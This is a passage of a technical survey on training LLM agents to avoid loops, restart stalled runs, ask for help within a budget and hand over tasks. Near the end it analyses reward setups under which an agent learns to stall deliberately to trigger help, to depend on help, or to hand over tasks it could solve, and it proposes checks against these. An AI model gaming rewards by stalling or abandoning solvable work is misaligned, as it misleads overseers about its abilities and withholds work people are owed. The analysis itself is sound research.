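Δ*S* is the student's average stagnation score minus the teacher's, *w* is 1 if the student's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *c*<sub>0</sub> scales the result. With *α* = 0.5, a wrong run whose stagnation score is 0.4 above the teacher's gets a margin of 0.7*c*<sub>0</sub>. A correct run with the same stagnation gets 0.2*c*<sub>0</sub>, so in this example the error adds 0.5*c*<sub>0</sub>, more than the stagnation does.

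Across eight student models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, progress-aware distillation raised accuracy over ordinary distillation by 4.7 percentage points on the kinds of task used in training and by 4.9 points on others. Runs took 11.6% fewer turns and used 20.7% fewer tokens. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several web searches, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 66.6% with ordinary distillation and 70.8% with progress-aware distillation. Two simpler remedies were also tested on this student, and neither improved on ordinary distillation. Penalizing repeated words during generation gave between 61.6% and 66.2%, depending on the strength of the penalty, and training on shortened teacher runs gave 66.4%.

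The ablation suggests that penalising stagnation is only a small part of the gain:

| Student | Ordinary distillation | Margin from wrong answers only | Margin from stagnation only | Both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.4% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.0% |

Adding the stagnation score to a margin based on wrong answers gained only 1.0 to 1.6 points. All three students did slightly worse when stagnation had a quarter of the weight than when it had none, which suggests that chance affects differences of this size. Most of the benefit probably comes from comparing the student's own runs with the teacher's. The last part of the loss also matters. Without it, and with a fixed margin, two students did worse than after ordinary distillation.

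These runs averaged about four turns and had at most ten, so the results may not apply to a coding agent that loops for 50 turns. The loss also lowers the probability of the student's whole run, including any useful steps, and Cao and colleagues suggest locating the stagnant actions more precisely.

### Branching from late steps and masking redundant ones

In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to identify, without an expert, the steps that determined whether a run succeeded. They work with agents that answer questions by searching, and noticed that a run with early mistakes can often still reach the right answer. When they cut runs just before the final answer and let the agent continue 32 times from the same point, the chance of at least one correct continuation was 10% to 25% higher than the success rate of a single try.

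Their training method therefore cuts a finished run near its end and samples new endings. If the run failed, the method looks for an ending that succeeds, cutting further back on later attempts. If the run succeeded, it looks for an ending that fails. The agent learns to prefer the successful ending, while the shared earlier steps receive the average reward of the endings, so a useful search followed by a bad answer no longer gets the full penalty for failure.

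The researchers acknowledge that keeping only endings with different results introduces a bias. Suppose an early search leads to success only one time in ten, and the method keeps sampling until it finds that success. If it then keeps one failure and one success, the search gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Branching can also encourage needless searching, because an ending that continues to search has more chances to find missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues counter this with redundant-step masking. For correct runs that are longer than the average correct run for the same question, they sample another ending from the agent's second-to-last response. If the new ending reaches the right answer in fewer steps, they remove the original extra step from the update and keep the shorter ending as a training example.

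With masking, a 4-billion-parameter agent had an average F1 score of 54.6 across three question sets, compared with 53.7 without it. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On one of the three sets, the agent scored 0.2 higher without masking. Masking had a clearer effect on behaviour in a later stage that allowed eight interactions. Without it, the number of searches grew quickly and training became less stable.

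The masked step receives no penalty, so any pressure to be brief comes from the shorter ending. The method also checks only near the end of successful runs, so an agent that searches to its limit and never answers needs a different treatment.

### Restarting runs during training

Another option is to abandon the stalled part of a run and leave it out of training. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) does this for a web search agent. If the agent writes 32,768 tokens in one attempt without answering, the software deletes everything except the instructions and the question, and the agent starts again. The agent can restart up to three times, and only its final attempt is used in the training update.

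| Test set | Accuracy without restarts in training | Accuracy with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| XBench | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 40.4% |

Accuracy didn't improve overall, but the agent wrote fewer extremely long responses, even in tests where restarts were off. This is a little surprising, since discarded attempts receive no penalty. One explanation is that the agent trains on attempts that end before the threshold, so more of its training examples are short successes. The risk is that an agent that stalls three times and then succeeds gets full reward for the final attempt, and the three stalled attempts don't count against it.

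Two other changes had much larger effects. Reducing the agent's context limit from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens cut its XBench accuracy from 59.8% to 22.8%, and the share of runs with a valid answer from 99.9% to 67.0%. Keeping every tool reply in the context, instead of only the last five, reduced XBench accuracy to 49.6%. It is therefore worth checking whether an agent runs out of context space or has too much old material to read before training it to escape long runs.

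### Learning to ask under a help budget

The methods so far improve what the agent does on its own, whereas *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model to decide at each step whether to call for help. The agent, a small Llama model, had to find objects and do household tasks in a simulation. The main form of help was a better-trained model that chose the next action.

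They first trained a process reward model, which estimates the chance of eventual success from each intermediate state. This worked for deciding when to abandon a task, but calling for help whenever the estimate was low worked badly. One step of help raised the estimate, so the small model took over again, soon ran into trouble, and needed help again. A good rule for calling for help has to account for what will happen after the help ends.

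The full method has three stages. In the first, the researchers run the agent on 1,000 training tasks and trigger help at random, with probabilities from 0 to 1. They record how often each action leads from one state to another, with and without help. Only this stage needs many calls to the helper.

In the second stage, a program works out the best policy from the recorded table. It gives a reward of 1 for success and subtracts a price *r* for each call. The expected number of calls from state *s* is

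$$M(s) = \begin{cases} 1 + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{help}}(s'\mid s)\,M(s') & \text{if the policy asks for help} \\ \gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{alone}}(s'\mid s)\,M(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*P* is the recorded probability of moving to the next state *s′*, and *γ* discounts later calls. The program asks for help when the extra chance of success exceeds *r* times a measure of the extra help used. It then adjusts *r* until the expected number of calls fits the budget. This takes minutes and needs no new calls, so a developer can try another budget with the same data. In the third stage, a language model learns to copy these decisions, which lets it handle states that aren't in the table.

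The results for the harder type of task were:

| When the agent gets help | Tasks solved | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random, on 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When the estimated chance of success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Learned policy, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Learned policy, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Learned policy, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

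The policy learned with a medium penalty per help call did almost as well as constant help, with about an eighth of the calls. With only 40 test tasks, though, its lead over random help amounts to six tasks. The call budget was also only approximate. At the low penalty, the program predicted 1.1 calls per task, but the agent made twice as many.

More help can also cause errors. Min and colleagues found that frequent help could put the small model in states unlike those in its own training runs, where it then chose invalid actions. They link this to the high-price setting, but their results show the fewest calls for help there, so it is unclear which policy suffered most. The problem didn't appear on the training tasks, presumably because the model had largely memorised them.

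### How requests change with the budget

A useful request needs good wording as well as good timing. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that could consult a larger one once while solving a maths or coding problem. The larger model received only the smaller model's question. Before training, the smaller model tended to ask for help less often on harder problems, and many of its questions left out information that the larger model needed. The advice often made the smaller model's answers worse.

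The researchers trained the decision to ask for advice separately from the wording of the question. They let the small model attempt each problem 16 times alone, and in one version labelled a problem as needing advice if the model solved it at most 12 times. The model then received a reward for asking for advice on those problems and for not asking on the others. A second model learned to write the question. It earned a reward only if the question was complete, the reply stayed within a token budget, and the final answer was correct.

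In the last stage, the small model learned to use the advice. Rewarding only correctness could have taught it to call the adviser on every problem, so the researchers split the run at the call. They rewarded the reasoning before the call mainly for a justified decision, with a small weight on correctness, and the reasoning after it only for a correct answer. Training never treated the adviser's words as the small model's actions, and the reasoning before the call got little credit when the adviser's help happened to lead to a correct answer.

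After the first stage, the call rate was about 20% on the fairly easy MATH500 set and 85% on problems from the AIME maths competition. The model also tended to call earlier on harder maths problems, although the reward didn't specify when to call.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate question writer for each budget. Those with small budgets usually asked about a specific subproblem, while those with larger budgets more often delegated the whole task to the adviser. As the budget grew, the accompanying instructions shifted from limits on length to requests for particular steps or code, and at 16,384 tokens they were nearly fixed templates. Because each budget had its own model, these results don't show how a single model would adapt as its budget runs down.

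The limit of one call also makes the problem easier than it is in a long coding run, where an agent might need help several times and has to decide whether an earlier answer is still relevant.

### The reward for handing over

A handoff ends the agent's attempt, so the training reward has to make it better than a hopeless attempt but worse than a likely success. Let success be worth 1, a handoff *h*, and failure −*f*. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, continuing is worth *p* − *f*(1 − *p*) on average. The agent should hand over when this is less than *h*, which means

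$$p < \frac{h+f}{1+f}$$

With a handoff reward of *h* = 0.3 and no penalty for failure, the threshold is 30%. A failure penalty of 0.5 raises it to 0.8 / 1.5, or about 53%. A developer who adds this penalty to discourage careless submissions therefore also trains the agent to hand over tasks it would solve half the time. To keep the threshold at 30% with the penalty, the developer would have to lower the handoff reward to −0.05.

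| Reward for a handoff | Cost of failure | Hand over when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 30% |

The right threshold for asking for help depends on how valuable the person's time is, how much harm a wrong result would do and whether the person can solve the task. The run-time escalation rule weighs the same factors, but training builds the chosen values into the agent's behavior, so changing them means retraining the agent.

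The formula also uses the agent's current ability. Suppose an untrained agent solves 20% of a type of task and could reach 60% with practice. If the threshold for handing over is a 30% success rate, the agent learns to hand over all of these tasks and stops collecting the successes it could learn from. One remedy would be to add the handoff reward only once the agent's success rate has levelled off, or to require a full attempt in some training runs.

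GRPO makes needless handoffs more likely because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small handoff rewards just as it magnifies small loop penalties. If an agent hands over in two of eight runs and fails in the other six, each handoff gets an advantage of +1.73, whether its reward is 0.3 or 0.05. Each success gets the same advantage in a group with two successes and six failures. Without the division, and with the average of the other runs as the baseline, a handoff worth 0.3 gets about +0.26 and a success about +0.86, which keeps the intended ratio between their rewards.

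ImpasseBench measured premature handoffs in finished models, so its results can't show which training reward caused them. A trainer could still use similar tasks to distinguish justified handoffs from needless ones, and reward a handoff only when the agent had enough evidence of a blocker.

### Stalling for help and depending on it

An agent can also learn to stall because stalling brings help. Suppose it solves a task alone 60% of the time, and a detector calls a stronger model whenever it loops, which raises the success rate to 90%. If an assisted success earns the full reward, the expected reward is 0.9 for looping and 0.6 for working alone. The agent could loop by chance at first, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the behavior without the agent planning it.

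A reward penalty for help removes the incentive here if it is above 0.3. On a harder task, where help raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%, the agent would still gain from help at a penalty of 0.35. The penalty has to apply to help that the detector triggers as well as help that the agent requests. If only requests carry the 0.35 penalty, the agent does better by looping until the detector triggers help. None of the studies in this section tested whether agents learn to do this.

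Dependence is harder to see because the assisted score may keep rising. An agent might solve 40% of tasks alone and 60% with help before training, then 32% alone and 72% with help afterwards. An outage of the stronger model would then lower its score by 40 points instead of 20. Some rewards directly encourage dependence. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier system called SWE-Protégé heavily penalises every run without a call to its expert, so even an agent that can solve the task alone has a reason to ask.

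Researchers have tried several remedies, though mostly for needless requests and not for stalling:

| Remedy | Has anyone tried it? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a price for each call | Yes, Min and colleagues | Well-timed help in a small test, but too high a price lowered success |
| Set a help budget | Yes, Min and colleagues and Kim and colleagues | An average number of calls can overshoot, and a generous token budget encourages delegation |
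| Reward calls only on tasks the agent often fails alone | Yes, Kim and colleagues | Calls became more frequent on harder problems |
| Test without help | Yes, Da and colleagues | The trained agent kept its gain without hints |
| Charge the same price for requested and detector-triggered help | Only proposed here | It would remove the advantage of stalling over asking |
| Make help unavailable in a random share of training runs | Only proposed here | It would give the agent practice alone, at the cost of more failed runs |

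Tests without help are the easiest to add. The trainer can run the agent on a fixed set of tasks at every checkpoint, with and without the oracle, and plot both success rates and the number of oracle calls. If the unassisted rate falls while the assisted rate rises, the agent is becoming dependent on the oracle. To check for deliberate stalling, the trainer can take tasks the agent used to solve alone and compare how often it loops on them with and without a rescue available. The agent has to know which condition it is in, because otherwise it can't behave differently.
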